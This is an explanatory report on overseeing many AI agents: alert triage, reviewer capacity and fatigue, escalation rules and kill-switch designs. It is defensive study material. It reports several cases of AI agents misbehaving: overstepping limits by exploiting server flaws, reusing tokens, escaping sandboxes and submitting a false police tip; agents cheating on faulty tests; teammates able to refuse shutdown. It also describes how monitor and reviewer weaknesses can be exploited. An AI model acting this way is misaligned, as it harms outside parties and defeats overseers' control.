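Many of the 1,009 alerts will have the same cause, and grouping them lets a reviewer dismiss harmless ones together. Alerts should share a group only if the command, its target and the type of credential all match. If 800 alerts concern the same clean-up command, for example, one of them may be about an agent that ran it in the folder that holds customer records. Grouping alerts by ticket also helps, since the 9 real ones may come from just two tickets, and a reviewer can then judge each series of actions as a whole.

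A second check can remove more of the false alerts. Suppose a slower monitor reads every flagged action together with its ticket, keeps 90% of the real alerts and wrongly keeps 5% of the false ones. About 58 alerts remain, of which 8 are real. The share of real alerts rises from under 1% to 14%, but the two monitors together miss about 2 in 10 harmful actions, compared with 1 in 10 for the first monitor alone. This assumes that the second monitor doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both use the same model and read the same log, the second may keep most of the false alerts.

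After finding a fourth break-in, Anthropic checked about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Choosing which transcripts to scan matters as much as the monitor. Anthropic's original review relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts and missed a set in which the models also had internet access, so Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

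Reviewing a random sample of work can reveal what the monitors miss, because the sample includes work that raised no alert. This works best for common faults. If 2% of completed tickets contain a bad repair, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling is weak at detecting rare harm. A reviewer who reads a random sample of 3,000 unflagged actions and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged actions are harmful. That rate would still allow nearly 100 harmful actions an hour.

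The company can improve these odds by sampling riskier work more often. It could check every deployment and refund, half of the changes to the checkout form and 1% of the changes to help pages. It should keep some random checks even in the low-risk group, because an agent can do something dangerous under a harmless title. Separately, people can handle only a limited number of checks and alerts carefully.

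### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

A log is only useful if someone examines it in time. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about cases where Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

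Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples of Claude getting around restrictions. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the site's software and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens that a local government's map page sends to browsers to reach data that normally costs money. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

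In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia on a police website on 18 July. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, so no person had chosen the page or the task. The model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect.

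Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Finding the tip took 72 days, and reporting it took another 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. The automated testing that produced the tip stopped only on the day Anthropic discovered it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

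Most of the usual checks would have missed this tip. The agent was running and completed its task, so neither a heartbeat nor a measure of failed tasks would have shown a problem. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with those instructions might have found no violation. A rule based on effects, such as flagging every message to an outside organisation, would have caught the tip but also flagged many harmless forms.

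Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new detection and blocking tools stopped all the known cases in tests. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the tools handle new kinds of behaviour or how often they block harmless actions.

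## How much human reviewers can oversee

Every alert, sampled ticket and permission request takes up some of a reviewer's time. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that overseeing agents depends on how people allocate their attention, whereas overseeing ordinary programs depended on giving commands. Attention can be measured in minutes, so before starting any agents, a company can estimate how many its reviewers can handle.

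### How many sessions one engineer can follow

Before they built Symphony, OpenAI's engineers could each manage at most three to five agent sessions at once. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that with more than that, switching between sessions became painful and productivity fell. Engineers forgot which session was doing what and spent time reviving tasks that had stalled halfway.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found similar numbers among 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. They often didn't notice when an agent stopped to ask a question. One participant had handed small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud, so the limit depends partly on how much the tasks overlap and how often they need an answer.

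Better displays can help a person oversee slightly more agents. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents are working, finished or waiting, and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. The average peak number of agents per person rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tickets per minute. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The tasks also did not require them to review any code, and checking more agents' work is harder than keeping more agents busy.

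A human reviewer cannot read everything that even one agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about five.

### The arithmetic of escalation

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each escalates a decision to a person twice an hour. If each review takes 3 minutes, the 2,000 escalations need 6,000 minutes of review, or 100 reviewers working without breaks. Five reviewers can handle at most 100 escalations an hour, or one per agent every ten hours.

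In practice, five reviewers can handle fewer cases because cases arrive irregularly, like the deployments described earlier, and reviewers need spare time to clear each burst. The table uses Erlang's formula again, for five reviewers who average 3 minutes per case.

| Cases per hour | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait before a review starts | Average number of cases waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
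| 80 | 80% | 1.7 minutes | 2 |
| 90 | 90% | 4.6 minutes | 7 |
| 95 | 95% | 10.5 minutes | 17 |
| 98 | 98% | 28.5 minutes | 47 |

A 9% increase in cases, from 90 an hour to 98, makes the average wait six times as long. At 100 cases an hour, the backlog grows without limit.

Real queues of agents probably perform worse than the table shows, because the formula assumes that cases arrive independently. If a shared test breaks, 60 agents may escalate within the same minute, and five reviewers would then need 36 minutes to clear those cases alone.

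Reviewers on large teams can be busy for more of their time without causing long waits. With 105 reviewers for the 2,000 cases, the average wait would be about 18 seconds, although each reviewer would be busy 95% of the time. The formula doesn't account for any decline in the quality of decisions over such a day.

### A model of tired reviewers

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. In his model, a program called a guard gives each action an agent proposes a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest. A dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

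r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th case, 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that he had labelled himself and varied the share that the guard escalated.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
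|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the guard escalates more actions. Turan says this follows from his assumption that reviewers tire. He simulated the reviewers rather than studying people, and his formula doesn't let them recover by taking a break. The percentages are also a poor guide to where a company should set its own threshold, because two-thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous and he chose many of them to be hard to judge. In most real queues, nearly every action is harmless.

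A needless escalation uses up attention that a later case may need. An attacker can exploit this by sending many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation with C at 25, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, a malicious action had a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless ones. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the chance rose above zero. At the shop, a stranger could flood the reviewers by filing dozens of ordinary complaints, so the queue should limit how many cases from outsiders reach them in an hour.

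### What people do with permission requests

Studies of real users fit the idea that people become less careful, though none has measured a fatigue curve like Turan's. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people probably under-report.

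Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined as 400 people carried out 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes. This rise is also hard to interpret, because approval could also increase if the agents improved or reviewers learned which changes to trust.

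*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains.

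Even when people have only a few actions to judge, they approve some they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the others to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began.

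| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model decides what to ask | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each and still let through 40% of the unrequested ones. Those who wrote rules did worse, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't say why they approved so many. He also recruited some members of this group later than the others, so assignment to it was not fully random. Still, the "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, without needing a reviewer's attention each time.

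### How often developers catch an agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest controlled evidence on reviewing finished work. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks using a coding agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

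Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore almost no help in deciding which approvals to check again.

The reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. Still, it suggests that the 3 minutes assumed in the earlier arithmetic may be too short for code. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, five reviewers can handle at most 30 cases an hour, or one per agent every 33 hours.

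A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had failed on the task just before, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though both samples are small. Detection also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong, although practice may explain some of the gain.

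A company could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting known faults among their cases, in a copy of the code that customers never use. This would also measure how much reviewers miss, though it would take a fair number of faults. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Advanced Python programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. Sabotage may be even harder to notice. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had warned them.

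Developers know that they take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, the same shortcut that failed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

### Four ways to spend reviewers' time

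Suppose the company's agents close 1,000 tickets a day, and five reviewers can each do six hours of careful review a day, or 30 hours in total. The table is based on assumed figures of ten permission requests per ticket, half a minute to review each request, and 10 minutes to review a finished ticket.

| Method | Cases a day | Hours of review a day | When a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve actions in advance | 10,000 | 83 | Before each action |
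| Review all finished work | 1,000 | 167 | Before release |
| Review a random 5% | 50 | 8 | Before release, for the sampled tickets |
| Review tickets that meet an exception rule | 100 | 17 | Whenever the rule applies |

Only sampling and exception rules fit within 30 hours, and the company can afford both together.

Approval in advance is the best protection against actions that nobody can undo, such as a refund or an email to a customer. It works badly as a general method because a reviewer has to judge thousands of steps, each without seeing where the task is heading.

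A reviewer of finished work can judge the task as a whole, but may find problems late. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and its visible symptom appeared a median of two-thirds of the run later. For a long ticket, a short check of the plan could prevent most of the wasted work. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred an agent to check in at important milestones.

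Reviewers may not be able to judge finished work from the result alone. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether agents can do ordinary research tasks properly. The scientists run set tasks and examine the outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching the agents work. Some tasks that looked complete turned out to rest on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. A reviewer with an unfamiliar ticket, without the laboratory's repeatable tasks and prewritten criteria, would probably find such faults harder to spot.

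Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and cannot do, see its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time. A pause button provides only part of that control. A reviewer who lacks the time or authority to use it may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

Random sampling takes the least reviewer time and can catch problems nobody foresaw, but it misses most individual faults. Exception rules direct reviewers to the work most likely to need review, provided someone has thought of the right exceptions.

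### Rules for escalation

With five reviewers and 1,000 agents, the rules have to reduce 2,000 cases an hour to about 80 if reviewers are to keep some spare time. That means settling 96% of cases without a person. The shop might require a person's decision in these cases:

- The action would delete data without a backup, move more than £50 or send a message outside the company.
- The change affects the checkout form or customer records.
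- Three agents have failed at the same ticket.
- An agent reports that a test or an instruction is wrong.

The harness should apply the first three rules itself. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that agents rarely signal uncertainty, so a company that waits for agents to ask will miss many important cases. Agents' reports are still useful, and the fourth rule ensures that a person sees them.

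Reviewers also need to see what an action would do. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request should show whether the user can undo the action. They also recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. He could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit he had meant to set.

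Refusals are easier to overlook in a shared queue. If a reviewer refuses a request and the agent gives up the ticket, another agent may claim it and put the same request to a different reviewer. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of approving an unrequested action, as in Yan's first group, the chance that at least one of three approves it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The queue should therefore store the refusal and its reason with the ticket, and the harness should enforce the refusal for every later agent.

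While an agent waits for a reviewer's answer, the queue can mark its ticket as "waiting for a person", stop other agents from claiming it and let the agent take different work. If nobody answers, the ticket should keep that status, because a system that approves requests after a timeout gives them the least scrutiny when reviewers are busiest.

When the review backlog grows, starting fewer risky tasks is usually safer than escalating less. If each payment ticket leads to two escalations and reviewers have time for 40 payment cases an hour, the queue should release no more than 20 payment tickets an hour. Agents can work on help pages in the meantime. Reviewers can also group identical requests, as they can with alerts, and settle the 60 cases caused by one broken test with a single answer.

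### Whether people can stay in the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that better rules are enough. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that using agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. A reviewer has to stay alert, remember what the agent has done and know the work well enough to spot an error. But people who mostly approve requests stop paying attention to them, and people who no longer do the work lose their skill at it. They draw on Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Developers may also use people's approvals to train later models, in which case careless approvals teach those models to repeat errors the reviewers missed.

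Their remedies include deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers, training people to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular practice in the work itself. These all take time away from reviewing, so the earlier calculation would have to account for them. If each of the five reviewers spent one of their six daily hours on practice, the company would have 25 hours of review a day instead of 30.

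There is fairly direct evidence that attention declines, some of it from people who use coding agents. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker here because much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot.

OpenAI's experience with Symphony suggests a way to reduce the strain of supervising agents. Much of that strain came from watching sessions, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that engineers could supervise tickets and results instead. An engineer can then concentrate on one hard problem at a time while agents do routine work. Product managers and designers can request a feature and receive a package to review, including a video of the feature in use. If an experiment turns out badly, the team loses little by discarding it.

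This works well for reducing switching between sessions, but people still have to check the results. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study reviewed only one finished result at a time and still missed most of the hidden defects. Checking also takes longer as output grows. After a sixfold rise like the one on some OpenAI teams, an engineer who used to review five changes a day would have 30, which would take five hours at 10 minutes each. Supervising results works best when a person can judge them quickly and discard the bad ones. A reviewer can see from a video that a new button works, but not that the checkout form has stopped checking names.

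### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to intervene and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates that law to 27 July. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed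 obligations and gives recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure as examples of standalone uses.

The shop's coding agents would probably fall outside these categories, but agents that assess loan applications from a shared queue could fall within them. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. If five people with six hours each had to oversee 3,000 credit decisions a day, they would have 36 seconds for each one.

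## Stopping, recalling and redirecting agents

To intervene, the engineer at the shop can act on the ticket, the queue, the claim, the credential, the agent's process or the network. The table lists these interventions roughly in order of force.

| Intervention | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Move a ticket down the list, or withdraw it | Early claims on that ticket, or all future ones | All work that agents have already started |
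| Close the queue | New claims on every ticket | Every task in progress |
| Cancel a claim | The agent's right to finish the ticket | The agent, until its harness acts on the change |
| Revoke a credential | Requests to services that check for revocation | The agent's reasoning, its local work and its use of other credentials |
| End the process | The agent's next steps | Programs it started, requests it has sent, and possibly the task, if another agent claims it |
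| Cut the network | Contact with other machines | Programs on the same machine, and anything the agent set running elsewhere |

### Withdrawing tickets and cancelling claims

Moving a ticket down the list delays it only if agents take tickets in order. Withdrawing it is more reliable, but an agent may claim it first. Suppose agent 12 claims the O'Brien ticket a second before the engineer withdraws it. If the queue simply deletes the ticket, agent 12 keeps working on a task that no longer appears anywhere. The queue should check that a ticket's version number hasn't changed before withdrawing it, as it does before accepting a claim. It would then refuse the withdrawal and show the engineer that agent 12 has the ticket, so that she can cancel the claim.

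Cancelling a claim only changes a record, so the agent keeps working until its harness reads that record and ends the session. A harness that renews its lease every 2 minutes would detect the cancellation within that time. If the harness doesn't check, cancelling a claim can lead to duplicate work. In Carlini's compiler project, deleting an agent's lock file would have let a second agent take the same task while the first kept working on it.

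### Why closing the queue is slow

Draining a queue means closing it to new claims and letting tasks in progress finish. It loses no work, but it can take hours. Suppose 500 agents are busy when the engineer closes the queue, and task lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. After t minutes, the expected number of agents still working is 500 × e^(−t/20).

| Minutes after closing | Agents still working |
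|---|---|
| 10 | 303 |
| 20 | 184 |
| 30 | 112 |
| 60 | 25 |
| 120 | 1 |

The last agent finishes after about 136 minutes on average. When n agents are still working, the next one finishes after 20/n minutes on average, so the total is 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500).

The long wait comes from the variation in task length. If every task took exactly 20 minutes and the agents had started at evenly spread times, 250 would still be working after 10 minutes and none after 20. Under an exponential distribution, a task that has already run for 20 minutes needs another 20 on average. An operator would have to check its own task lengths to see which case is closer.

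After the queue closes, the 500 agents each work for another 20 minutes on average, or about 167 hours in total. That is acceptable before planned maintenance or a change of model, but it is a poor response to an agent that is deleting safeguards, because the agent could keep deleting them during that time. The engineer can combine draining with a deadline, for example by closing the queue, waiting 30 minutes and then ending the remaining sessions (about 112).

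Under Kotliarskyi and colleagues' specification, a team can drain Symphony by lowering the limit on running agents. The change takes effect without a restart and doesn't end runs already in progress.

### Revoking access, ending processes and cutting the network

Revoking credentials can be faster than draining. If an issuer has been renewing ten-minute tokens every 2 minutes and stops, every agent loses access 8 to 10 minutes later. If services check each token with the issuer, revoking a token ends access at the agent's next request.

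But the agent may still be running, and it may try to get around the refusal, as Claude did on some of the websites in Anthropic's report. An agent that loses access to the code store might look for another password or another way in. The engineer should therefore normally revoke the credential and end the process at the same time.

Ending a coding agent's process may not stop everything the agent started, such as a test server or a long script. Managers of ordinary computing jobs have dealt with this problem for years. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility*, a guide for users of Norwegian research computers, lists separate commands to cancel a job that has not started, to stop a running job and recover its output, and to stop a running job and abandon its output. The ordinary stop command also ends the job's subjobs and removes them all from the queue. An agent harness likewise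 needs to stop everything the agent started, and the engineer will usually want to keep the output as evidence.

Cutting the network stops an agent from reaching anything outside its machine, including its model if that runs on another company's computers. It also stops operators from receiving the agent's logs or sending it new orders.

Companies are therefore tempted to leave a few connections open. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then reduced the connections its models could use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When OpenAI set agents to search these services for weaknesses, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service,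 which gave them limited internet access.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to test the barriers, including by trying to communicate with agents the company is trying to isolate them from. An organization that cuts off a group of agents would also have to consider the shared queue, since an agent that can still write tickets can still influence agents outside the group.

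### When another agent takes over

Ending one agent may interrupt the work for only a few seconds. With 500 agents and tasks that average 20 minutes, an agent finishes every 2.4 seconds on average. If the engineer ends agent 12 and the O'Brien ticket returns to the top of the queue, the next agent to finish its task will claim it. If something in the ticket caused the trouble, such as hostile text in a customer's complaint, the new agent will read the same text.

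A central scheduler can also restart work that someone has stopped. If someone ends a Symphony agent's process by hand, the scheduler treats this as a failure and tries to start another run ten seconds later, as long as the ticket is still in an active state.

The engineer should therefore hold the ticket before she ends the agent. A quarantine state does this if the queue rejects every claim on the ticket until a person releases it. The queue should keep the ticket's text and claim history, and the harness should keep the agent's files and logs. If the ticket has already led to three follow-ups, she needs to hold those too until she knows whether their wording came from the same complaint.

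The queue can also quarantine tickets automatically by limiting retries. Suppose the shop has 1,000 sound tickets a day, and 10% of attempts at them fail by chance. A limit of one attempt would send 100 tickets to people, a limit of two would send 10, and a limit of three would send 1. But more attempts also create more chances for harm. At the 7% cheating rate Vaid found among agents working alone, three attempts at a ticket with a faulty test have about a 20% chance of producing a cheat. The shop might allow three attempts at a help page but only one at a refund, since a failed attempt may already have moved money.

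Retry limits work badly when failures share a cause. If the test server breaks for an hour, agents could use up all three attempts on every ticket they try, and the queue would quarantine hundreds of tickets that have nothing wrong with them. When failures suddenly rise across many tickets, the queue should pause all claims instead.

Symphony's retry rules set a delay between restarts but don't limit the number of restarts. The delay is 10 seconds after the first failure and doubles after each further failure, up to 5 minutes. If an agent stopped responding as soon as it started, the scheduler would wait 5 minutes, end the run and try again after the delay, or about 140 times a day. Some of these failures may be requests for help, because the specification allows a team to treat an agent's request for user input as a failed run.

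### Symphony's stop procedure

In Symphony, a person stops an agent by changing the state of its ticket. This avoids the problem of a second agent taking over, because the change that ends the run also makes the ticket ineligible. The procedure has four steps:

1. The engineer moves the ticket out of its active state in the issue tracker.
2. At its next check, by default within 30 seconds, the scheduler fetches the current states of all tickets with a running agent.
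3. If the ticket is in a final state, such as "Cancelled", the scheduler ends the run and deletes the agent's working folder. If the state is neither active nor final, such as "Human Review", it ends the run and keeps the folder.
4. If the scheduler can't fetch the states, it leaves all agents running and tries again at the next check.

The scheduler makes this check before it starts any new work. It also looks for agents that have produced no events for 5 minutes, ends their runs and queues them for a retry.

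Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't report any failures of this procedure, so the following risks are inferred from its rules. The first is that an engineer who moves a ticket to "Cancelled" because the agent did something alarming will also delete the folder that might show what it did. A team can have a script copy the folder before the deletion, but the scheduler deletes the folder even if the script fails. A separate "Held" state that is neither active nor final would be safer.

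An outage of the tracker is more serious because stop orders can't reach the agents. They keep working, possibly until the outage ends. By default, a time limit cuts off any turn of an agent's work after an hour, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. The design makes sense for routine coding, where stopping all ten agents whenever the tracker fails would waste work. For agents that can issue refunds, the shop would need a second way to stop them that doesn't use the tracker.

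A third risk is that an agent could undo a stop by accident, since agents usually write the ticket states. Suppose the engineer moves the O'Brien ticket to "Backlog" five seconds after a check. Fifteen seconds later, agent 12 follows its instructions to keep the status up to date and sets the ticket to "In Progress". At the next check the ticket is active, so the scheduler leaves the agent running. A misled agent could do the same deliberately. The shop could prevent this by letting only people move a ticket out of "Held", or by keeping a list of stopped tickets that agents can't edit.

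The 5-minute rule, like a heartbeat check, can't detect harm done by an agent that stays active. It can also end useful work, since an agent waiting for a quiet six-minute test might lose its session every time. The team can lengthen the limit or switch it off.

### Stopping a teammate in Claude Code

Claude Code agent teams support both shutdown requests and direct stops. If the user asks the lead to shut down a teammate, the lead sends it a shutdown request. The teammate can agree and exit, or refuse and explain why. A teammate that agrees still finishes its current request or tool call before exiting, which Anthropic warns can take time.

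A teammate's refusal to stop can be useful. If it is halfway through changing a database, for example, it might explain that stopping now would leave the records inconsistent. But a lead that can only ask a teammate to stop does not have control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, because it cannot terminate the work. In auto mode, the classifier that reviews messages between agents can also block the request.

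If a teammate runs inside the main terminal, the user can interrupt or stop it without its agreement. Pressing Escape while viewing the teammate's transcript interrupts its current turn, and pressing "x" with the teammate selected stops it.

If Claude messages a stopped teammate during the same session, the software restarts the teammate, restores any saved conversation and gives it the message as its next prompt. The lead might do this in good faith because it still needs the result. A user who stops a teammate for doing something harmful should therefore also tell the lead not to contact it or give its task to a replacement. The software also hides the rows of idle teammates after 30 seconds, so a user may think they have stopped when they are still running.

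The engineer can also interrupt a turn to redirect the agent. She can press Escape, tell agent 12 to restore the name check, and let it continue with what it has learned about the checkout form. This preserves more work than Symphony's "Rework" state, which starts again with a new agent. However, if the agent has read hostile instructions, they remain in its context after the correction. If the engineer suspects this, a new session with a cleaned-up ticket is safer.

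### OpenAI's Control Room

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions in its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later, after confusion over whether it should have stopped.

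OpenAI announced a central system for such cases on 9 November. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. It covers all the company's research jobs that use model output, including training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and gets an identifier, which ties it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run.
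2. The job attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine, which runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engines refuse the job's later requests.

The stop therefore needs no cooperation from the agent or the program that runs it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI chose this layer because research code is decentralised and changes often, whereas the inference layer has fewer and more uniform routes. The delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that helps the system handle many requests. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

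An agent writing at 34 to 47 tokens per second, the range Long and colleagues cite, could produce about 1,200 to 1,600 more tokens in 35 seconds. That is enough for several commands, and a job with 500 agents could produce 500 times as much.

Control Room and Symphony handle their own failures in opposite ways. Control Room, a safety system, fails closed, meaning that if it goes down, the engines refuse every request and research stops instead of continuing uncontrolled. This is safer for powerful models in training, but it makes every research job depend on one service.

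A stop ends only the model's output. The job's own code keeps running, so a command the model has already issued can finish. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job can get no more output through the controlled system, but this does not cover what happens outside that system. If the remaining code had an internet connection like the one in September, it could in principle send requests to another company's model. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training should prevent this as long as the barriers work.

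According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, how many of those stops followed false alerts, or any independent tests of the system under different conditions. The 35 seconds also start only when the order arrives. In September, confusion about whether the run should have stopped took up some of the 2.5 hours, and a faster switch would not shorten that delay.

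A shared queue could use the same method with the ticket number as the identifier. The harness would attach the number to each request for model output. The engineer could then issue a stop order for the O'Brien ticket without first finding out which agents were working on it. The order would cut off all of them, including any agent whose lease had lapsed and whose name no longer appeared in the queue.

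Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown. Such a rule could help where no outside switch reaches an agent, for example when one agent has to ask another to stop. But a model might not follow the rule, so a company would still need a switch that works without the model's cooperation.

### Effects that remain after a stop

Stopping an agent, even immediately, doesn't undo what it has already done. After a review of its models' activity, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Such notice lets an affected organisation check its own systems.

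Reversal restores the earlier state, and works when someone has saved that state and nobody has yet acted on the new one. Compensation is a new action that makes up for the old one, such as a payment that corrects a wrong charge. Suppose agent 12 has done all of the following before the engineer stops it:

| Effect | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the name check from the code | Restore the earlier version | Faulty orders that customers placed in the meantime |
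| Changed 300 customer records | Restore the old values, keeping any valid changes made since | Parcels already sent to the wrong address |
| Refunded £42 to the wrong person | Ask for the money back | The loss, if that person refuses |
| Emailed 300 customers | Send a correction | Whatever customers did after reading the first email |
| Posted a password on a public page | Replace the password | Anything a stranger did with it first |

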